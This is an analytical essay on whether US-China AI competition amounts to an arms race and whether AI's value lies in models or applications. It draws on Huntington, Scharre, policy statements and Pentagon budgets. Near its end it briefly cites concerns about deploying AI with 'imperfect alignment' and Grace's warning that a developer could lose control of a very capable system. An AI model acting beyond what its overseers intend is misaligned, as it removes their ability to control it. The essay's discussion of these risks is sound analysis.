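# Whether AI competition is an arms race, and whether value lies in AI models or their applications

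## What an arms race is, and what the layers of the AI industry are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising what is in a picture. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable general systems, and many more build products on those systems. Politicians and executives often describe AI development as a race, and sometimes as an arms race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, already found such language becoming more common, in military contexts and elsewhere. They thought it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals.

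Debates about AI competition tend to involve two questions. The first is whether the rivalry has the features of an arms race or is some other kind of contest, and the terms used to discuss it come from the study of war. The second is whether the gains from AI go mainly to the companies that own the best models or to whoever puts models to use, and here the terms come from the economics of innovation.

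### The marks of an arms race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This gives three marks to look for: rivals build up in response to each other, what each side gains depends on its strength relative to the other's, and what they accumulate has a military use.

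An arms race must be reciprocal, so some military buildups don't qualify. Huntington gives the example of the United States Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to what any other power was doing. A government may also buy arms to help an industry or reduce unemployment. A practical test is whether a country would have built less if its rival had not built up its own forces. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes much the same distinction between reciprocal competition and "parallel modernization", in which two armed forces renew their equipment at the same time for their own reasons.

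Arms races are wasteful because what matters is relative strength. If two countries with ten battleships each both build ten more, neither is stronger against the other, and both have spent money that could have gone elsewhere. If only one had built, its gain would have been the other's loss. Most goods are different. A family with a new refrigerator is no worse off when the neighbours buy one too.

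Military use is harder to establish for AI than for a battleship because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across many industries. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. None of those is a weapon, although modern armed forces depend on all of them. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA objects that AI is a software tool made mostly by private firms seeking profit. But the same model can help both a bank and an attacker find flaws in the bank's software, so military use is probably a matter of degree.

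Some scholars add a threshold for spending. Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition Scharre adopts, held that military budgets ordinarily grow 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. He used the term "arms race" only when rivals' budgets grew simultaneously by more than 10 percent a year, sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent, because of the rivalry itself. Huntington set no threshold and counted improvements in the quality of weapons as well as increases in their number. A cheap but intense rivalry over better weapons could therefore meet Huntington's definition but not Wallace's. Some of the disagreement over whether AI competition is an arms race is about which definition to use.

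### The security dilemma

Two states can end up arming against each other even if neither wants to attack. The steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe, and the others react. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Scharre's example is the speed of decisions in war. Suppose country A lets software decide when to fire, because software reacts faster than officers do. A may only want to survive a surprise attack, but country B cannot be sure of that. B's slower forces might lose the opening exchange, so B automates too, even if the software makes worse decisions than its officers would. Neither country then has an edge, and people in both have less control over how a war starts, spreads or stops. High-speed automated trading similarly contributed to "flash crashes" in finance, in which prices swing sharply within moments. Regulators responded with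 circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker among themselves.

Making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's argument that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in return. Arming does harm when each side's reactions leave everyone worse off than restraint would have. A security dilemma can exist without a surge in spending, so Scharre thinks the term describes military AI better than "arms race" does.

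### Three other kinds of contest

A race to be first is a contest with a finish line, where only the first to cross it wins the prize, though the loser may still earn something. In the standard example, two laboratories look for the same drug, one patents it first, and the other is not allowed to sell what it has found. Economists have long studied such contests as research-and-development races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI as one of these races and adds a risk of disaster that research creates and all the competitors share.

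One side can start racing because it believes the other is, even if that belief is wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recalls that many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb did so because they feared Germany would have one first. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one.

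Ordinary market competition has no finish line. Companies that sell access to AI models win and lose customers every month, and several can make money at once if customers value the service at more than it costs to provide. Customers also gain from lower prices and better products. But a young market can resemble a race to be first. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, cites research on innovative industries that begin with intense competition "for (rather than in) the market", after which many firms leave and a few large ones remain. If AI follows that path, being early could be worth a lot even without a patent.

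The last kind is a contest over adoption, where the aim is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. This contest has no finish line either, and both sides can gain, because one country's factories can install electric motors without stopping another's from doing the same. Governments may still care who adopts faster. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, and that this kind of industrial wealth later became military power. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the military contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", in which the side whose organisations can absorb the technology has the advantage. One obstacle is certification, which Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China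 AI Race* can take more than 12 months for a model used in American national-security work, by which time developers will have released newer models.

One rivalry can contain several of these contests. Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, treats the commercial and national-security sides of US–China competition as two different games. That seems right, so evidence about one side does not settle questions about the other.

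### The AI stack

The industry itself comes in layers, which people in the business call the AI stack. Frost and colleagues count five.

The bottom layer of the AI industry is computing power, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them. The second layer is infrastructure, meaning the data centres and cloud services that rent out computing by the hour. Amazon is one of the large providers. The third layer is data: the text, images and video that models learn from, and the tools for managing them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is active in this layer and has a large store of video in YouTube.

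The next layer is AI models. Model developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, that train general-purpose models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and charge for access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

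Applications are the top layer. An application firm uses a model, either its own or another firm's, to build a product for end users. Abridge, which NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* mentions as a health care example, makes software that transcribes patients' visits and handles the paperwork that follows.

Others divide the industry differently. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, puts energy at the bottom and leaves out data. Electricity limits how many Nvidia chips customers can run. The five layers of Frost and colleagues have the advantage that *The geography of AI firms* (2026) sorted 1,246 firms in 32 economies into them.

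According to Frost and colleagues, many of the largest companies work in most or all of the five layers, including Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the US and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. The big American firms each worked in about two layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Others have stayed specialised, such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on chips. When the bulletin appeared in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier in models but sold little computing or cloud service to others. Both were building capacity in those layers through partnerships and investment deals.

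This complicates any argument that sets models against applications. A company that works in several layers can give away its product in one to sell its product in another. Graylin says that Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud business. The top two layers also overlap. Cursor, an application company that makes a programming tool, presented an advanced coding model as its own, but Graylin reports that it had adapted Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model.

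### Creating value and keeping it

Value creation is the total benefit a technology produces. Value capture is the share of that benefit that a firm keeps as profit. The two can differ greatly.

A hypothetical tool saves a hospital $100 of staff time and sells for $5. The application firm that sells it pays $3 of that to a model developer, the developer pays $2 to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider spends $1 on electricity and replacing worn-out chips. Ignoring other costs, the tool creates $99 of value. The hospital keeps $95, the application firm $2, and the developer and the cloud provider $1 each.

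Something worth 100 to a customer may sell for only 5, usually because the customer has an alternative. If a free tool would save the hospital 95, nobody can charge more than 5 for one that saves 100. If the free tool would save only 40, the limit rises to 60. A seller's price depends on how much better its product is than the next best one, so a very useful technology can earn its makers very little.

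So it matters whether people who say that value lies in applications mean that applications create the value or that their makers keep it. Huang writes that applications are "where economic value is created". This is hard to dispute, since a model has to be used before it can save anyone time, but it leaves open who keeps the money. The claim also suits Huang as a seller of chips, because every successful application needs more of them.

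Discussions of value capture usually start with the economist David Teece. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), he tried to explain why innovators often earn little from their inventions while customers and imitators do well. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, which are the other things needed to make money from an invention, such as distribution, customer data or manufacturing. His later version, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and lost the market to an imitator. For a firm like Abridge, the complementary assets would presumably include contracts with hospitals and a working connection to their patient records.

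Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply this framework to AI that generates text and images. They first examine appropriability, or whether a firm can control the knowledge its innovations produce, and then whether a newcomer needs specialised infrastructure or capabilities that established firms can ration access to. Some of those assets lie below the models in the stack, in chips and data centres, so the value that model developers fail to capture may not go to application firms.

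### How the two questions connect

The prize in a race to be first is the difference between what the first to arrive earns and what a later arrival earns. It can be small even in an enormous market. If the first developer to reach some new capability earns 60 and one that gets there six months later earns 55, the prize is 5. A developer has little reason to skip a month of safety testing for a prize of 5, but it has ten times as much to gain from skipping it if the prize is 50.

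Where profit lies therefore affects the incentive to race. If customers and application firms keep most of the gain, and rivals can soon offer a model nearly as good as the best one, a company benefits little from hurrying to have the best model. It benefits much more if the best model commands a high price for years or lets its owner take over the layers above it. The same reasoning applies to agreements on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival until the firm deploys them. In its model, the longer the delay between developing and deploying capabilities, the larger the lead a firm can build by breaking the agreement, and the more tempting it is to break it.

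Governments may compete over AI for reasons that have nothing to do with profit. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate the world could alone set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. Artificial general intelligence here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption of a decisive military advantage, which makes racing attractive, also makes the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Thin profits for model developers would weaken a company's reason to hurry much more than a government's, unless the government also came to believe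 that a lead in models does not last.

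## How governments, companies and critics describe the competition

The United States government describes AI as a race and says it intends to win. Chinese leaders more often object to one country dominating AI, and several researchers think "race" is the wrong word. Nearly everyone who speaks about the competition wants something from the audience, so their statements are limited as evidence.

### American officials

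The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, is the fullest American statement of the view that AI competition is a race. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office; David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They begin by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and they compare this to the space race, which they say America won.

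The space race had a finish line, the first Moon landing, but Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio do not name one for AI. A country with the largest ecosystem one year can lose that position the next. Setting standards is more like winning a race, because a standard that thousands of companies have built on is expensive to replace.

Later, the plan describes something more like a contest over adoption. It identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of models. It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. Its first recommendation is to cut regulation, but it also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of the national-security risks of frontier models. One section is about countering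 Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so Graylin is wrong to write that the plan does not mention China.

Democrats use similar language. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released R1, a competitive model built with far less computing power than people assumed its American rivals needed. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Sputnik was the Soviet satellite of 1957 that many Americans took as proof that their country was falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that people in Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each major Chinese model since R1 by asking who is winning.

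One of those models was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see). Sacks called the result concerning and blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

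*Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that others reacted to the same model differently. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, questioned what American companies had got for about $1 trillion of investment. Sacks also attacked American companies' own guardrails, calling "woke lobotomized models" an enemy of competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). A coding test is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Sacks had been recommending lighter regulation for years before Kimi K3 existed, so we can learn little from his reaction about what the model changed.

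President Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 shifted on the dangers of AI but hardly at all on China. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that on September 13 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed warnings about the technology on unnamed "negative forces". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that the next day he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was a hoax. On September 26, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he refused to slow AI development or cooperate with China on it. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

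By November, Trump sounded milder. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he claimed that China has no such restrictions, and he opposed any rules that would leave America in "a deep second position". On November 19, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation. In line with these statements, his government had moved days earlier to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

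Sacks argued that America was in danger of losing and Trump argued that it was leading by a lot, but both concluded that it should avoid new restrictions. These arguments aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a country can have reason to hurry whether it is ahead or behind. But if both are reasons for speed, the case for speed doesn't depend on who is ahead. A large lead could equally be a reason to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down by as much as they are ahead without falling behind.

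Trump's claim about Chinese rules also looks wrong. Graylin describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and says the government reviews models before companies release them to the public. These reviews may have little in common with the safety tests Anthropic proposed, so they do not show that China is being more careful, but they do mean American developers would not be the only ones waiting for approval.

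### Chinese leaders and state media

Liu and Widder quote Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrating R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead, with the United States following. On its website, Xinhua also accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry with chip restrictions and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, spoke more sharply at a conference in Malaysia in September 2026. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him as saying that China "will never allow" any country to achieve AI dominance. He accused the United States of militarising AI and said that Beijing would strengthen its own position. He also suggested that China's control over rare earths, metals used in many weapons and electronic devices, could limit what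 the American military does with AI. Gao describes an American military build-up and promises a Chinese response, which is close to Huntington's definition of an arms race. However, he is a commentator and holds no government office.

Xi himself was more conciliatory. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit he called for the two countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. He may well mean it, but one would also expect this position from the country in second place, because the leader gives up more under rules that bind both sides. Trump's refusal to cooperate while the United States is ahead follows the same logic.

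American specialists on China say its government has a different goal. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to reach artificial general intelligence, and that they are developing every layer from chips to applications. The government's programme for spreading AI through the economy is called "AI Plus".

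Companies do not always share policymakers' goals. Graylin writes that Chinese developers compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. He adds that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it sees critical national interests at stake.

### What companies gain from talking about China

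Companies that sell to the American military were among the first to argue that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how two of them, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative government contracts. Their arguments may not have caused the increase, since the defence secretary had already warned of China's ambitions in 2019.

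Model developers have made the argument too. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) discusses a newspaper article in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that if China took the lead, it would force American companies to hand over user data and might build new cyberweapons. He also called for huge investment in data centres and power through partnerships between government and industry, from which OpenAI stood to benefit. Werner thinks developers adopted this language partly to keep regulators away and partly because competition with China is almost the only thing both American parties will fund.

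She does not think it is all salesmanship, because she concludes from the early writings of Altman and Amodei that both sincerely believed AI was a winner-take-all contest. A company can believe in a threat and profit from describing it, and the threat may also be real. It is therefore hard to infer a speaker's motive from a statement that serves their interest, since an honest speaker and a cynical one would say the same thing.

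The people describing the competition have different commercial interests in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "there's no scenario where China runs US companies off the road", according to Newcomer's account of the fight over open-weight models. Graylin notes that most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia chips, so the company had little to gain from restrictions on those models. Investors also have a stake. When the White House published its plan, The Hill found that outside observers generally agreed with it about the race, and quoted Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, calling it "an AI arms race". Graylin thinks that developers and their investors are the loudest believers in a decisive advantage because they want lighter rules and public money. Graylin himself has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

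Anthropic's proposal would have let the government block the company's own models and included penalties tied to global revenue. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose this, which gives its statements more weight. But the proposal is also consistent with Sacks's accusation that companies favouring such controls are "seeking regulatory capture", meaning that they want rules that will keep smaller rivals out.

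Companies' lobbying may reveal more than their descriptions of the competition. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American developers would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. This inference is reasonable, but a developer could also oppose open weights because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

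### Other descriptions of the contest

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing in different areas from American ones. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the article lists these areas as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Chan attributes the difference both to government policy and to constraints on the industry. If policy is the stronger cause, China may continue to prefer cheap, widely used AI, but if the main cause is a shortage of chips, it might join the American race as soon as it can get enough of them.

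Graylin divides AI competition into four types. A simple race is a contest to reach a benchmark first. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and denying technology to the other. An innovation race goes on for many rounds and has many winners. In a platform race, the advantage goes to whoever has the system that most others build on. He believes the United States is putting its money into the first two while China increasingly competes in the other two, where he expects more lasting value.

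This is closer to the White House plan than Graylin suggests. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also want other countries to build on American technology, and support open-weight models partly because these could become global standards. They and Graylin agree that the choice of platform matters, but disagree about whether dominance is possible and whether keeping chips from China helps. A platform race can also have a prize if users find it hard to switch.

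Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, starts from Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asks what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more hospitals using AI. Bauschard accepts that the United States should not simply stop while China continues. But he thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter. A higher place on a leaderboard does not show that a country has gained such an ability. Bauschard's test is useful because applying it means identifying a particular capability, how long the advantage would last and whether the other side has a defence.

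Liu and Widder go further and argue that the preoccupation with winning keeps people from asking basic questions. They compared how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1: the US government, Chinese state media, Reddit users and users of the Chinese site Zhihu. DeepSeek had trained on the H800, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export controls. American officials saw the chip as evidence that the controls had gaps, while the state news agency Xinhua took it as proof that they had failed. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

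Liu and Widder conclude from this that the commentary does more than describe the race. Their comparison shows that people can draw opposite lessons from the same chip, and that enthusiasts in both countries are less persuaded by the official story than their governments are. But it does not show that the rivalry is imaginary. Whatever people say about the export controls, they restrict what Chinese companies can buy.

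### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of claiming that there is one. The main worry about the claim is that it could be self-fulfilling. In Werner's account, American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage. Chinese leaders can hear this too, and if they believe it, they have reason to catch up by any means, including stealing models, or to stop the leader by disrupting advanced chip production. Americans would then feel they had been right to hurry. The danger may grow with the American lead, since Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

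The obvious reply to Werner is that rivals respond to capabilities rather than words. Chinese planners can test American models and count American data centres, and they would presumably want to keep up even if every American politician spoke of cooperation. Much of Werner's own evidence supports this reply. She cites American controls on chip exports, China's restrictions on the chip materials gallium and germanium, and a $47.5 billion fund for the Chinese chip industry announced in May 2024. A country that can no longer buy the best chips has a reason to make its own, whatever politicians say. Werner also concedes that whether China catches up depends far more on factors such as talent, capital and hardware than on how Americans frame the contest.

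Two other claims count against the simple version of the argument. If Graylin is right that the Chinese government did not expect DeepSeek, the model behind the "Sputnik moment" was not Beijing's response to American rhetoric. If Chan is right about Chinese policymakers' goals in April 2026, years of American talk about racing to artificial general intelligence had not persuaded them to join that race.

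Liu and Widder make a version of this argument that is harder to dismiss. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which then become evidence for the claims. American officials took R1 as a reason to build data centres faster, even though it had needed so little computing power. On this account, the claims help to fund capabilities that a rival then has to match, so words and capabilities are not really alternatives.

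It is hard to know how much of the spending would have happened without talk of a race, because companies also build data centres to serve paying customers. Separating the two causes would require a period in which race talk grew while the technology did not advance, or the reverse. There has been no such period since DeepSeek released R1, because new models and new warnings about losing have tended to appear in the same week.

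## Comparison with past arms races

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War are the usual examples of arms races. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made earlier ones obsolete, and Germany began building ships of the same type. In 1909 British ministers disagreed over whether to order four or six more, but they ordered eight after a public panic about German shipyards. When war began in 1914, Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster, more lightly armoured type) and Germany had about 17.

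The nuclear race involved much larger numbers. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 31,000 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, overtook the United States in the late 1970s and had around 40,000 weapons by 1986.

In both cases, as James Lewis notes for CEPA, people could see who was ahead by counting battleships or bombs, though he adds that the count does not show whether anyone can use them effectively. AI has no obvious unit to count, so it is easier to compare it with these cases on separate features of an arms race: whether rivals build in response to each other, whether their gains are relative, and whether what they build has a military use.

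### Building in response to a rival

Britain would have ordered fewer ships in 1909 if Germany had not been building them. It is harder to say that countries and companies would build less AI without their rivals. American chip controls and China's fund for its own chip industry do look like action and reaction. Companies react to each other too. According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" after DeepSeek released R1 to work out how DeepSeek had built it. But car makers also take apart each other's cars, and that is not usually called an arms race.

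American military purchases have several causes. Deterring China is one of the Pentagon's four stated priorities, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also describes how cheap, partly autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. The Pentagon would probably want such drones even if China had none. The first mark is therefore present, but much weaker than in 1909.

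### Relative gains

Most uses of AI lack this feature of an arms race. Scharre expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, such as higher productivity and better health care, and a country keeps those gains whatever its rival does.

Hacking is closer to the naval case, since one side's success is usually the other's loss, but AI can still help both sides. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that finding a flaw in software is much the same as knowing how to fix it, so countries could use AI to repair their own systems before anyone attacks them. He was unsure whether they would, because many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for a long time. Attackers may also be more willing than defenders to release an unpredictable AI system on a network.

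### Military use and military spending

Lewis's objection that AI is not a weapon has become harder to maintain, because Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model that businesses use for office work, has helped direct American air strikes. The American military chooses targets with the help of Maven, a system from Palantir. According to Steckler, an official told reporters that image recognition had raised the number of targets Maven's operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, though Steckler does not think this brought strategic success.

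A technology can have military uses without armed forces spending much on it. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Including private investment would make the figure much larger, but most private investment in AI does not go into weapons.

By October 2025, Scharre was citing a figure of about 1 percent, also from Bloomberg. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said. He thought the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter.

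The Pentagon has since asked for much more. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the command systems that connect different forces. That is about 4 percent of the total request of $1.45 trillion, and roughly four times what a Senate committee has proposed to spend on buying and developing the F-35. The Pentagon wants another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Much of the drone money would go through one small office, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

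If Congress approved all this, Scharre's remark about priorities would be out of date. But $46 billion of the AI money is a one-off sum for government-owned computing centres and portable computing units. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes this sum in a $350 billion package that needs a separate law. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion for the drone office is in the regular budget. Without the $46 billion, the share for AI and command systems falls back to about 1 percent.

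The separate law now looks unlikely. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves only about $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, including an extra $3 billion for the drone office. The Pentagon could still find money for cheap autonomous weapons by giving up some expensive traditional ones, as its technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested according to Freedberg's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).

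Wallace's threshold for an arms race was that both rivals' military spending grew by more than 10 percent a year after inflation. The full request would raise American military spending by 44 percent in a year. With only the regular $1.1 trillion, the rise is about 9 percent before inflation, and much of the money is for munitions, missile defence and ships. China's announced military budget grew by about 7 percent a year in the first half of the 2020s. Its true spending may be higher, and it publishes no comparable figure for AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts American defence spending at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. By Wallace's standard, this is still not an arms race, although Congress could bring the American side much closer to one by approving the full request.

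Scharre sees the contest as mainly about adoption, based on an estimate that the American military was five to ten years behind the frontier. With a gap that large, he argued, American developers' lead of six to twelve months over Chinese ones "means nothing". Steckler's account of the obstacles to adoption supports this view. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and drones require harder changes to training, supply and doctrine. The United States also has no adequate substitute yet for the Chinese components it would need to mass-produce autonomous drones, whereas Britain in 1909 probably did not depend on German parts for its dreadnoughts.

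Maven is a partial exception to Scharre's estimate, because a frontier model reached its operators well under five years after its release. Software is easier to adopt than aircraft. Steckler expects a war with China to remove many of the obstacles, though not the technical and industrial ones. A lead in models might matter more in such a war than in peacetime.

### Untested systems

Scharre warns that belief in a race can do harm even if there is no arms race. Commanders who think a rival is about to field a system may field their own before they have tested it properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure from a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme skipped these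 tests without pressure from a foreign rival, but a rival would presumably add to the pressure.

There are signs of this attitude in military AI. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some safety organisations of using a supposed arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and so speeding up military adoption. Scharre worries that China's armed forces may take more risks with testing because they feel behind, or because Xi Jinping has ordered them to deploy something.

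Skipping tests may not speed up adoption. Steckler recommends keeping the Pentagon's testing but modernising it, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. If he is right, a military that hurries could have fewer AI systems in use, even if it acquires more.

### No finish line and leaking knowledge

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. In their view, the only lasting victory would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) similarly contrasts AI with projects that had a clear end, such as building a nuclear weapon.

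The lack of a finish line is a good objection to calling AI a race to be first, but a weaker objection to calling it an arms race, because arms races have no finish line either. Most of the nuclear arms race came after the United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945.

They also argue that knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. By comparison, the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the first American test.

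Companies can also copy a model by training another on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it.

Leaks may not help China overtake the leader, since a country that copies everything four months later stays four months behind. But they make the prize smaller and give the leader a reason to be secretive, which makes cooperation harder. Some technology also leaks very slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in these have lasted for decades because making them takes enormous factories and skills that nobody can learn from a document. AI models leak much more easily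 than the ability to make the chips they run on.

### Whether going faster helps the faster side

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of the field, raised a different objection in a 2023 article for TIME. In an ordinary arms race, a country that gets far enough ahead wins, but Grace argued that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". If a developer loses control of a very capable system, the developer suffers along with everyone else, so rushing could be a mistake even for someone purely selfish.

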